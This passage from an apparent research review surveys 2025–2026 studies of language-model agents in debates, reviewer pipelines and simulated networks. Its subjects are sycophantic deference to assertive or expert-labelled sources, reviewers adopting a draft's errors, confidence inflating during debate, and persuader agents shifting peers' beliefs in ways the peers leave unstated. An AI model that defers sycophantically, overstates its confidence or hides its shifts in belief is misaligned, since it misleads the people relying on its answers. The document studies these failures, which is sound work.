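In a second experiment, one person and one language model disagreed. The tested models seldom changed their answers, but when they did, they moved towards a human expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the task. If the person was a friend instead, they moved towards the friend only 28% to 40% of the time, and otherwise towards the other language model.

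Cho and colleagues found that a peer's education had a smaller effect. A peer with a graduate degree changed 51% of answers, compared with 46% for one with a high school diploma. Relevant expertise made more difference on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Peers described as experts in the right field changed 72% of answers, and experts in other fields changed 46%.

Simulations that make one agent a physician and another a mathematician may therefore give them unequal influence before either writes anything. Deferring to experts is often sensible, but these experiments can't show whether the models defer the right amount, because the experts' accuracy didn't depend on the label. Experiments could test this by telling the model how often a source is right, as some of the prompts in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) do.

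### A plain wrong answer

False claims can also spread without force or authority. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, studied a common arrangement in which one agent drafts an answer and another reviews it. The reviewer had its own evidence, such as passages containing the answer. The tasks included writing database queries and answering questions that required several facts. The reviewers were GPT-4o mini and four newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.

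The researchers first identified 2,667 cases in which a reviewer could answer a question correctly from its own evidence. When the reviewers also saw the draft, they answered incorrectly in 297 of these cases, or 11%. For one combination of reviewer and task, the error rate was 32%. In 77 of the 82 errors the researchers examined, the reviewer had adopted the draft's specific mistake.

Several controls suggest that the draft's content is the cause. On the database task, GPT-4o mini lost 17 correct answers when it saw the draft, but only 2 when it had the same number of attempts without it. Calling the draft "unverified tool output" instead of a teammate's work made no detectable difference, though neither label mentioned expertise. When Gong and colleagues reversed a draft's conclusion but kept its format and the evidence it cited, accuracy moved in the direction of the new conclusion in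 all 11 combinations they tested. Changing only the final answer and one sentence stating it had a significant effect in four of nine.

In a sample of written reasoning from the two stronger models, reviewers cited the right evidence but still followed the wrong draft. Telling reviewers to prioritize their own evidence didn't help. But correct drafts also led reviewers to correct answers they would otherwise have missed. The gains nearly offset the losses, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

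Nobody instructed the drafting agent to sound confident, so overconfidence isn't necessary for an error to pass from one agent to the next. Tone may still matter, because a draft that states its answer without a hedge is already fairly assertive, and the experiment had no hedged drafts for comparison. If adding "I'm not sure, but" had reduced the 11% to 5%, for example, the missing hedge would have accounted for more than half of the effect.

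### The same claim, worded firmly or tentatively

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, come closest to this comparison. They asked 14 open models, including Google's recent Gemma 4, roughly 42,000 factual questions and added a user's opinion in 21 forms, including "I am very sure that the answer is X" and "I am not very sure that the answer is X". The opinion contained no argument, so the models could respond only to the proposed answer and its wording.

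The tentative version was the least persuasive of all 21, whether the user was right or wrong. The three features that mattered most were expressed confidence, the source of the opinion, and whether the user presented it as shared with the model. Claims about the user's own expertise, social pressure and authority over the model changed accuracy by at most two percentage points.

The effect of confidence was limited, though. When the opinion was wrong, the most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X", which cut average accuracy from 57% to 28%. The next most damaging, an opinion from an unnamed expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points, so "I am very sure" can't have lowered it by more than that. Confident wording also generally made less difference when the opinion was wrong than when it was right. This weakens the hypothesis, because it suggests that firm wording by itself helps true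 claims at least as much as false ones.

The speaker in this experiment was a user, and developers train models to be helpful to users, so models may defer less to other agents. Seo and colleagues found that an opinion attributed to ChatGPT was less persuasive than the same opinion from a friend, an expert or an article. This agrees with Bajaj and Tiganj's finding about experts and language models.

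It also matters whether agents reward emphasis or penalize hedging. *Style over Substance?*, a study of AI peer review, tested the two separately by editing 504 scientific papers. Adding hedges to a confidently worded paper consistently lowered its scores from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Removing emphatic words significantly affected only the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated the emphatic version higher.

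An earlier experiment with job interviews, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), also found a penalty for hedging. Seven models scored confident answers 0.41 to 1.30 points higher than hedged ones. Part of the difference may reflect content, though, because the confident answers sometimes contained more information. In one pair, the hedged candidate enjoys "breaking down complex issues", while the confident one also mentions efficient algorithms.

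These results fit those from the reward models that Fein's team tested, which also gave hedged answers lower scores. Giving an answer a high score isn't the same as believing it, but if listening agents behave the same way, an overassertive agent gains influence mainly by leaving out its doubts. For example, if two agents are each 60% sure of opposite claims and only one says so, that agent would lose influence to the other, even though neither has better evidence.

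Hedging may also affect how sure the listener is. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models' confidence in their own answers fell about nine times as much when no peer committed to an answer as when six did. This result comes from groups of peers, so it may not hold for a single hedged message.

The most direct test of a peer's tone comes from Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. Eight small open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, each started with an assigned probability for a claim. They then read a message giving a peer's probability in neutral, assertive, hedged or wordy language. The peer's number stayed the same across the four versions, so tone could vary without changing the peer's stated certainty. If the listener's probability moves from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ after it hears that the peer's is $x_j$, the weight it gives to the peer is

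$$\lambda = \frac{x_i' - x_i}{x_j - x_i}$$

For example, an agent that moves from 20% to 35% after its peer reports 80% gives that peer a weight of 0.25, which corresponds to *h* in the averaging models.

Wording changed the weight for most of the models, and Dhayalkar attributes this to the certainty the words expressed rather than the length of the message. But 5% to 24% of the changes, depending on the model, had a negative weight, meaning the listener moved away from its peer, which the averaging models don't allow for. The tested models also changed their answers when they heard from nobody, so some of these moves may have had little to do with the peer.

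For some models, the differences between wordings were too small to detect in a single exchange. But when Dhayalkar used the measurements to simulate 30 rounds of contact among 10,000 agents, changing only the wording shifted the final average belief substantially. For seven of the eight models, average belief in the claims ended lower with assertive wording than with neutral wording.

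## Experiments on group discussion over several rounds

The effect of a confident message on one reader could grow or fade over several rounds of discussion. Researchers usually study this through *multi-agent debate*, in which two to seven agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. These experiments can show whether discussion itself makes agents overconfident, and whether calibrated agents mislead each other less.

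### Rising confidence in debates

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. In each debate, one model argued for a motion and another against it. Each wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech it privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. The average bet rose from 72.9 after the opening to 77.7 after the rebuttal and 83.3 after the closing speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both models' final bets were above 75.

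Only one side can win a debate, so the two opponents' chances of winning must add up to 100% and can't both be above 50%. If both say 83%, at least one of them is too high by 33 points or more. Both could occasionally have good reason to go above 50%, since each bets before it sees the other's latest speech, but this can't explain an average bet of 83%. Half of all debaters win, whoever the judge is, so that average is 33 points too high. This is useful because the AI judges often disagreed about who had won, and the calculation doesn't depend on their decisions.

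Prasad and Nguyen then had models debate copies of themselves, which removes any reason to expect an advantage:

| Opponent | Average bet after opening | Average bet after closing |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| A copy of itself | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy of itself, with both bets visible | 63.5 | 74.2 |
| A copy of itself, after being told the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |

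Seeing the bets of an equally confident opponent barely changed the rise, but a prompt that asked debaters to consider how their opponent could win cut it to about 3 points.

These bets measure how strongly a model expects to win, not whether it believes the claim it defends. The researchers assigned each model a side, so a model could expect to win while doubting its own case. The experiment also had no control condition in which models wrote three speeches without an opponent. The bets may have risen because the models kept rereading and extending their own arguments, rather than because of anything their opponents wrote.

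### Confidence in wrong answers

Experiments in which agents discuss questions with known answers are more relevant to the spread of false beliefs. Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks for *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), in fields including medicine, finance, ethics and programming. The tasks typically used three, five or seven agents based on open models. In most of the non-programming tasks, agents first answered alone, then saw each other's answers, explanations and confidence scores for up to four more rounds.

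Average confidence rose by 10.5 points, to 89.3, in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.5 points, to 93.1, in those that ended with a right one. The starting averages were therefore about 79 and 88. Discussion cut the gap from roughly 9 points to 4, which made confidence a poorer guide to who was right. Agents that changed their answer also became more confident, even when the group ended up wrong. Vamosi and Forkert found something similar in their two-agent debates, where models that conceded often became more confident in their opponent's answer.

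Some of this difference may have innocent causes. A group that starts at 79 has more room to rise than one that starts at 88. Most discussions also stopped as soon as the agents agreed, so the final scores were often taken at the moment of agreement, when even a sensible agent would be more confident.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that agents' confidence in the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with their confidence in the first, but only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for answers given with 60% to 70% confidence. Discussion made confidence a slightly better indicator of correctness. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 54% in the first round to 61% in the second (guessing would give 50%).

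### Comparing agents with themselves alone

Agents also change their answers without any discussion, as Chuang and colleagues' isolated agents did. If 20 of 100 agents change their answers after reading their peers' responses, but 15 of 100 similar agents do so when asked to think again alone, the discussion accounts for only about 5 of the 20 changes. Each round of discussion also gives agents another attempt at the question, and the extra computation alone could improve or worsen their answers.

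*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared group discussion with a solo condition in every test. It used three open models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters each. In the group condition, three copies of the same model discussed 2,400 questions. In the solo condition, the same agents answered the same questions over the same number of rounds but saw only their own earlier responses.

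To find out when agents change their minds, the researchers made them answer right after reading that round's messages, before they wrote any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new answer at that point, compared with 22% in the solo condition. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 52% and 35%, so much of what looks like instant persuasion in that model also happens without peers.

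Three rounds of debate raised the group's accuracy only slightly over a simple majority vote taken before any discussion, by 1.2 percentage points for two of the models and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points for Llama. Debate had a clearer advantage over solo thinking for Llama, but only because Llama's answers got worse when it rethought them alone. A study needs both comparisons to avoid mistaking that advantage for a benefit of discussion.

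All three agents also gave the same wrong answer more often after debating than after thinking alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 points depending on the model. Batra and colleagues measure the loss of independence by dividing the number of agents by the design effect, which depends on how strongly agents tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after thinking alone.

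This suggests one way discussion could make agents overconfident. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and independently give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is about 93% likely to be right. If two of them copied the third, it is still 70% likely. An agent that treats copied agreement as independent evidence will be about 23 percentage points too confident. Batra's team didn't measure stated confidence, so this is only a possible explanation of what Pitre's team found.

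Another of their results fits the idea that debaters persuade themselves. Relabelling a peer's message as the agent's own earlier response, with the wording unchanged, raised the odds of the agent choosing that message's answer over its rival by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the message elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect.

Newer models may change their answers much less during discussion, at least on matters of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 political and social questions. Agents ended with the answer they had started with in 92% to 97% of cases. Their stated agreement with each other varied far more. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when instructed to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when instructed to be hostile. An agent that writes "I agree"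 has therefore not necessarily adopted a claim, which is a good reason to measure adoption with a separate belief probe.

### Agents with assigned beliefs

Experimenters can also tell agents what to believe and how firmly. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave each agent a "belief box", a part of its prompt that lists statements with strengths from 1 to 5. They also told each agent how open-minded to be. In their model, an argument with force *a* changes the strength of a belief from *v* to

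$$v' = v + \lambda a$$

where λ is the agent's open-mindedness, between 0 and 1. An argument that pushes a belief down by 3 points would take a fully open-minded agent from 5 to 2, but an agent with a λ of 0.2 only from 5 to 4.4. The agents didn't calculate this. After reading the arguments, they simply reported a new strength.

The researchers tested Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o mini on 46 ethical cases, such as whether an insurance seller had acted in bad faith. For each case, people had already argued both sides and a judge had picked the better argument. Agents told to be more open-minded changed their belief more often after a counterargument, although GPT-4o mini seldom changed its belief. This happened whether the counterargument was the better or the worse one, so open-mindedness made agents easier to correct but also to mislead. Cho and colleagues had found that telling agents to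 be stubborn made almost no difference, so experimenters can't assume such instructions work.

In a second experiment, one agent spent four rounds trying to talk another out of a strongly held belief. In all three models, the persuader was more effective when the view it was defending was in its belief box at strength 5 than at strength 1. This suggests that surer agents are more persuasive, though the strength might have changed the persuader's wording, its arguments or both. The persuader always defended the side that the judge had preferred, so the experiment doesn't show that a strongly held false belief would also spread.

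### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, come closest to testing Ghafouri and colleagues' conjecture that calibrated agents are less likely to mislead each other. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to state their confidence accurately on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' confidence into account.

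They start from a model of debate that Choi and colleagues published in 2025. Each agent keeps a running tally for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. Whenever it hears an answer, it adds 1 to the tally. If all the agents start with the same tallies and hear everyone, the expected probability of the right answer stays the same from round to round, so debate neither helps nor hurts on average. Zhu and colleagues change the rule so that each answer adds the speaker's confidence *w*, between 0 and 1, in place of 1:

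$$\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)} = \alpha_{i,t-1}^{(k)} + \sum_{j} w_{j,t-1}\,\mathbf{1}\{y_{j,t-1}=k\}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}$ is agent *i*'s tally for answer *k* in round *t*, and the sum covers every agent *j* whose previous answer $y_{j,t-1}$ was *k*.

For example, suppose an agent has a tally of 2 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, then hears one peer give the right answer and another give the wrong one. Under the old rule, its belief in the right answer stays at 50%. Under the new rule, if the peer that is right has a confidence of 0.9 and the other has 0.4, the belief rises to 2.9 / 5.3, or 55%. If the confidences are swapped, it falls to 45%.

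Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average if more confident answers are more likely to be right. Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Belief in the right answer would still rise if every agent overstated its confidence by the same factor. But if every agent stated its average accuracy as its confidence, all of them would be calibrated, every answer would get the same weight, and debate would again make no difference on average. The condition also has to hold for the question under discussion. If agents are more confident in the wrong answers, as with a common misconception, weighting answers by confidence would spread the error.

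The training used reinforcement learning. With *z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for confidence was proportional to

$$z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w)$$

This reward is highest on average when an agent states its true chance of being right. An agent that is right 60% of the time scores an average of −0.67 by stating 60% and −0.98 by stating 90%, because confident errors are penalized so heavily. In the debate training, the agents also received a reward for answering correctly. They soon learned to skip the discussion and just answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical".

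The first stage of training, which covered only confidence, improved calibration but did not make it perfect. On hard questions, the expected calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.17 for Llama and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Qwen. Confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which matters more under the tally rule. The chance that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one rose from 64% to 76% for Llama and from 58% to 75% for Qwen.

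The main experiment used groups of five copies of one model, which debated for five rounds. These are the average accuracies across six sets of questions, covering mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge, calculated from the published results:

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
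| Debate from varied starting answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied starting answers, with training to pick the right answer | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Confidence training | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied starting answers, with confidence training | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The researchers sampled ten starting answers and chose a more diverse set of five. Confidence training raised accuracy by 5.2 points for Qwen and 4.2 points for Llama compared with ordinary debate, but by only 1.3 and 2.5 points compared with a vote without debate.

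Training of any kind might help, so the fairest test of the confidence reward compares the two trained groups that began with varied answers. The groups with the confidence reward scored 2.0 points higher for Qwen and 0.9 higher for Llama, and were ahead in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. The most direct support for the conjecture comes from another test, in which the researchers started Qwen groups from the same first answers as an ordinary debate. With confidence training, the agents corrected more of their wrong answers and kept more of their right ones.

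### Whether calibration is what helps

The experiment had no group that shared badly calibrated confidence, so the gain might come from sharing any confidence scores, calibrating them, or learning how to use them. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) is a useful comparison because the researchers calibrated confidence without retraining the models. They tested 30 pairs of open models on five tasks, such as detecting hate speech and answering college-level questions. The two agents in each pair answered, exchanged their reasoning once and answered again. The researchers used separate questions to fit a formula that converted each agent's raw confidence into a more accurate probability.

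One method they tested, from earlier work by Lin and Hooi, shows each agent the other's confidence. It did about as well as ordinary debate, which lowered the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, by an average of 3.6 points compared with the better agent answering alone. When agents saw each other's confidence, the loss was 3.4 or 3.7 points, depending on how the researchers estimated confidence. Agents may therefore gain little from seeing a peer's calibrated confidence unless they also learn to use it, as Zhu's agents did. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

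Elahi and colleagues did better by leaving the decision to a program outside the discussion. The program accepts an agent's revised answer only if the agent's confidence rose by more than a set threshold, and then combines the two agents' confidences. On average, F1 scores were 0.7 or 1.2 points higher than the better single agent's, although ordinary debate did better on the college-level questions.

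Their formula for combining confidence also shows how much agreement is worth after a discussion. If two independent agents give the same answer with confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$, the combined confidence is

$$\frac{c_1c_2}{c_1c_2+(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}$$

If two agents are each 80% confident and their evidence is treated as independent, their combined confidence is 94%. This was too high in the experiments, because agents that have read each other's reasoning partly repeat the same evidence. In 118 of 120 cases, the best correction was to give the combined evidence less than full weight, with a median weight of 0.65. That weight lowers the 94% to 86%, and the correction cut the calibration error by almost half. Two calibrated agents can therefore produce an overconfident group estimate if nobody accounts for their discussion.

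A social network has no program that collects everyone's answers, so Zhu's approach, which changes the agents themselves, is closer to what the conjecture describes. But the experiment still differs greatly from a cascade. The groups had only five agents, all copies of one model, and every agent read all the others. The researchers measured the accuracy of the final vote, not how far a false claim spread. The agents exchanged numerical scores along with their reasoning, so we can learn little from the result about the effect of hedges or firm wording. The training also requires questions with known answers, and such answers are hard to find for many of the claims people argue about online.

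Every agent in a group also had the same training, and a group with mixed training might be more vulnerable. Under the tally rule, an agent that always claims 100% confidence carries as much weight as two honest agents at 50%. Teaching agents to trust confident peers could therefore help an overconfident newcomer mislead them, unless they also track how often each peer is right.

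## Network simulations in which agents differ in certainty

In most of the debate experiments, every agent read every other agent's messages, so a claim never had to pass through one agent to reach another. Two larger simulations used networks in which each agent heard from only some of the others. In one, Savcisens and colleagues measured each agent's initial certainty and checked whether it predicted what happened later. In the other, reported in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, one or two agents argued for a position with their certainty fixed at 100%. Neither team set out to test the conjecture about overconfidence, but these are the closest tests so far on networks of more than a few agents.

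### Starting certainty in CoevolveSim

Savcisens and colleagues ran their program, CoevolveSim, 2,560 times, once for each combination of four populations, 32 networks and 20 medical statements, half of them true. Every agent ran on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. One version was the general-purpose model, and 14 had further training in fields such as clinical medicine, chemistry and mathematics.

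The program asked each agent whether the statement was correct, incorrect or neither, and read the probability the model gave to each answer. An agent's certainty is the probability of its most likely answer. The table also shows the share of agents that gave the most common answer, which the researchers call consensus:

| Population | Starting certainty | Starting accuracy | Consensus at the start | Consensus after ten rounds |
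|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, one role | 81% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| General model, 16 roles | 83% | 64% | 93% | 97% |
| Mixed models, random roles | 72% | 60% | 70% | 88% |
| Mixed models, matching roles | 72% | 60% | 72% | 86% |

All four populations were overcertain, by 11 to 19 percentage points. The size of this overcertainty depends on the statements used, and the researchers deliberately chose statements that the models judged with varying accuracy, including some that nearly all the models got wrong. In a preliminary test, the medical model was almost completely certain that the claim "ethinylestradiol treats dry cough" was false, but only 1 of 15 other combinations of model and role judged it correctly.

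The models trained for programming and mathematics called every statement correct, and "correct" was always the first option on the list. Some of the measured certainty may therefore reflect a tendency to choose the first option, which would look the same as confidence in the medical claim.

To measure how much agents changed their minds, the researchers added up the changes in the three probabilities from one round to the next and halved the total. An agent that goes from 70%, 20% and 10% to 60%, 30% and 10% has moved by 10 points. Less certain agents moved more. The slope was −0.16 (p < .001), so an agent that started 95% sure would move about 5.6 points less per round than one that started 60% sure. This difference is large compared with the average movement in the mixed populations, which was 12 points per round.

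This result doesn't mean that the agents that were more certain were unreasonable. Suppose that hearing from the neighbours cuts the odds that an agent's answer is correct to a third of what they were. By Bayes' rule, an agent that was 60% sure falls to 33%, a drop of 27 points, while one that was 95% sure falls to 86%, a drop of 9. Both have given the neighbours the same weight. But if the 95% was unjustified, the agent needs much more contrary evidence than it should to give up its answer. The result therefore fits the idea that overcertainty makes false beliefs harder to correct. However, the researchers tested the effect of certainty, not excess certainty, and didn't report separately on agents that were sure and wrong.

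Certainty also protected agents much less in some populations than in others. Agents that started more than 95% sure moved by only 0.3 points per round in the general-model population with 16 roles, but by 4.7 points in the mixed population with the same roles. One likely reason is that 93% of agents in the general-model population gave the same answer from the start, so they rarely met disagreement. The models with special training may also be easier to sway at any level of certainty.

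### From individual certainty to group agreement

A group's average starting certainty did not predict how much its consensus changed (p = .21). This seems to count against the hypothesis, because certainty affected individuals without affecting the group.

The estimate is fairly precise. The reported slope and p-value imply that if one group was on average 10 points more certain than another, its consensus could have risen by between about 2.4 points less and 0.5 points more than the other group's. By comparison, replacing the general model with mixed models increased the change in consensus by about 14 points. A large effect of average certainty therefore looks unlikely, at least in this design.

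The test covered fewer levels of average certainty than its 2,560 runs suggest. In three of the four populations, every network had the same combinations of model and role, so a group's average certainty depended only on the statement and took just 20 different values per population. Another feature of the statements, such as how familiar the drug is, could have hidden an effect of certainty or produced a false one.

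Average certainty is also a poor way to detect one overconfident agent. Raising one agent's certainty from 60% to 100% raises the average of a 48-agent group by less than one percentage point, but in the averaging models that agent could eventually win over everyone else.

Savcisens and colleagues looked for agents with unusual influence. They measured how far an agent's neighbours moved in the same direction as the agent one round later, then subtracted the movement expected in randomly rewired networks. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 5.8% of the variation in influence in the mixed population with random roles, 3.0% with matching roles, and less than 1% when all the agents used the general model. The researchers compare the more influential agents to opinion leaders, but they didn't report whether these agents were more certain.

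This measure would also miss the kind of leader that is a concern in the averaging models, because it gives no weight to rounds in which the agent doesn't change its own position. If an agent held its position for ten rounds while all its neighbours adopted it, the measure would show no influence.

A further analysis suggests that individual differences are not needed to explain how much a group agrees. The researchers fitted simple equations to some of the runs and used them to simulate the rest. An equation that used only an agent's current answer and how the whole population was split came within 1.5 to 8.5 points of the real level of consensus, on average. Adding each agent's model, role and neighbours' answers did not improve the match. But the comparison covers only the size of the largest camp, so an equation could match perfectly even if its simulated agents agreed that a drug works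 while the real ones agreed that it doesn't.

The main results on consensus have the same limitation, because when consensus in the mixed population rises from 70% to 88%, the agents that change sides may be joining a correct majority or a mistaken one. The conjecture is about false beliefs, but Savcisens and colleagues measured accuracy only before the agents interacted. They have published their code and simulation data, and each statement has a known answer, so someone could calculate whether groups that began more overcertain ended up with more false beliefs.

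Even with that calculation, we would learn nothing about assertiveness, because agents saw only their neighbours' roles and a count of their answers. Certainty could affect the network only by making an agent keep its answer for longer. In the averaging models' terms, it could raise the weight an agent gave to its own belief, but not the weight other agents gave to that belief.

### Random and small-world networks

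Half of the CoevolveSim networks were random, meaning every pair of agents had the same chance of being connected. The others were *small-world* networks. To build one, a program arranges the agents in a ring, connects each to its nearest neighbours, and moves some of the connections to agents chosen at random. The resulting network usually has high clustering and short paths between any two agents.

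The shape of the network had little effect on consensus. In the mixed population with random roles, consensus rose by 19 points in random networks and 17 points in small-world ones. Across all four populations, mixing the models had a larger effect on consensus in random networks. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but it was only about a sixth as large as the effect of mixing itself.

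Even this small difference may come from the number of neighbours agents had rather than from clustering. In the first half of the networks the researchers selected, agents averaged 12 to 16 neighbours in random networks and eight in small-world networks. The researchers then added networks with overlapping numbers of neighbours to allow a fairer comparison, but their main analysis combines both halves. They also averaged their results on certainty over both network types, so we don't know whether agents who are certain matter more in one type than in the other.

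### Persuaders whose certainty never changes

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* reports 4,400 simulation runs in which agents could read each other's posts. The runs covered 55 policy statements, such as "All recreational drugs should be decriminalized", on five networks. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025 or earlier. In every run, one persuader argued for the statement, and in half of the runs a second persuader argued against it.

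After each round, the program gave the ordinary agents a belief probe with seven possible answers and scored each agent by averaging the answers' values, weighted by the model's probabilities. For example, an agent that gives 60% to "somewhat agree" and 40% to "neutral" scores 0.70, so the probe can detect a shift too small to change the agent's most likely answer. The researchers also gave each model the same probe with no persona, posts or network to measure its default belief.

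The probe's prompt included the posts the agent had seen, so the agent's score partly reflects the text in that prompt. The persuaders kept posting until the end of the simulation, and the researchers didn't probe the agents again afterward, so the scores can't show how long the new beliefs would have lasted.

The program never probed the persuaders' beliefs, but recorded them as 1.0 or 0.0 throughout. Persuaders were told in their prompt that they strongly believed the statement and should convince the others, so their "complete certainty" is part of the role rather than a measurement of the model. A model that doubts that prisons should be abolished, but has to argue for abolition, may be overassertive without being overcertain. No runs had a persuader that was only 60% sure or one that hedged, so the effects of a persuader's certainty can't be separated from those of its goal, persistence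 or arguments. Policy opinions also can't be scored for accuracy, so there is no basis for judging any agent overcertain.

### One persuader or two

A lone persuader was fairly effective. With GPT-4o, 53% of ordinary agents moved at least 0.10 towards its position and ended on its side, though some of these had leaned that way from the start. On most topics, average belief moved away from the model's default position and towards the persuader's.

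With two opposed persuaders, average belief ended much closer to the model's default. Similarly, Probine and colleagues found that agents with assigned opinions drifted towards a view that seemed to come from the model. Two equally committed sources may largely cancel out, so that the outcome depends on the model's default. Certainty would then mainly help an agent that nobody contradicts. But a lone persuader that hedged might have done just as well, because no one was arguing the other side.

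Agents also strongly resisted persuasion when their default position was opposed to the persuader's. Both GPT models tended to disagree with statements about cultural and social norms, such as "Children should always defer to their parents' decisions." This was the only topic on which their average belief was still below neutral after ten rounds, whether there was one persuader with fixed certainty or two.

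The researchers also reversed the persuaders' opening statements on four topics while keeping the agents and networks the same. In three of the four combinations of GPT model and number of persuaders, the average belief moved in the opposite direction. The exception was GPT-4o with one persuader, which the researchers attribute to the model's strong default position. This test had only 32 runs, but it suggests that what a persuader argued for mattered more than its place in the network.

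Competition between persuaders also made beliefs less stable. With two persuaders, 58% of GPT-4o agents started neutral and then changed direction at least twice, about three times the share with one persuader. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the researchers assigned more neutral starting beliefs in the runs with two persuaders. The 58% also includes agents whose beliefs changed quite little, as long as the changes added up to at least 0.10 over ten rounds. Still, 25.5% of GPT-4o agents ended up against the statement when a second persuader opposed it, compared with 4.5% when none did, so the second persuader turned some agents against the statement as well as weakening the first one's influence.

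### Direct and relayed messages

A cascade requires agents that adopt a claim to pass it on successfully. To look for this, the researchers distinguished between *direct exposure*, in which an agent sees a persuader's own post, and *relayed exposure*, in which the position reaches it through another ordinary agent that is already on the persuader's side. They then fitted a regression to predict each agent's change in belief in each round:

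$$\Delta b = \alpha + \beta_{\text{direct}}\,x_{\text{direct}} + \beta_{\text{relayed}}\,x_{\text{relayed}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the number of exposures of each kind, β is the change in belief associated with one more exposure, α is the change expected with no exposure, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. With two persuaders, the equation has separate terms for each. These are the results for those runs, in points on a scale from 0 to 100:

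| Model | Direct, in favour | Direct, against | Relayed, in favour | Relayed, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.55 | −0.69 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.42 | −0.55 | +0.04 | −0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.25 | −0.37 | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.31 | −0.50 | +0.02 | −0.53 |

Agents saw each persuader's posts about 50 times in a run, so these small effects add up. The researchers estimate that direct exposure shifted agents by a total of 16 to 26 points towards the statement when the persuader argued for it, and 22 to 32 points away when the persuader argued against it. For relayed messages against the statement, the estimated total was only 1.5 to 5.3 points. This suggests that the agents responded mostly to the persuaders' own posts and that relayed claims contributed little.

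The figures for direct exposure are reliable because they kept the same sign and stayed significant when the researchers controlled for the agent, round, network, topic and previous belief. Relayed exposure had no such stable estimate. With GPT-4.1, the estimate for a relayed message against the statement shrank to −0.03 points when the researchers used all of these controls except previous belief. Adding previous belief changed it to −0.45, slightly larger than the −0.43 for a direct message under the same controls. A relayed message might therefore have almost no effect or as much as one from the persuader itself. This uncertainty matters a great deal for the conjecture because cascades can grow only if relayed messages persuade.

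The researchers describe the results as associations rather than causal effects, partly because they didn't assign exposures at random. An agent near the opposing persuader started with a more negative belief, and so did many of its neighbours, so it saw more relayed criticism for reasons that also affected its own belief.

With one persuader, neither kind of exposure was consistently associated with changes in belief, even though beliefs clearly changed. This may be because a straight line fits these runs badly. For instance, GPT-4o agents' beliefs changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so most later exposures came with little further change.

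The design also leaves little room for relays to have an effect, because persuaders are well connected and post in every round. A better test of cascades would have the persuader post once and then stop. Any later adoptions would have to come from posts still in the feed or from other agents.

### Shifts that agents don't put into words

The agents seldom said that their beliefs had changed. The researchers looked for explicit changes of position and found that 0.18% of ordinary agents' messages reversed an earlier view, 0.11% hardened one and 12.4% softened one. These are shares of messages, not agents, so they aren't directly comparable with the 53% of GPT-4o agents that ended on the lone persuader's side, but most changes in belief evidently went unstated.

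Agents did echo the persuaders in other ways. By the second or third round, 94% of their messages used a type of appeal that a persuader had already used, such as citing what other people think. The agents also hedged often, usually lightly. An agent can use the same kind of argument as a persuader without agreeing, so someone who read only the messages could easily misjudge the agent's position.

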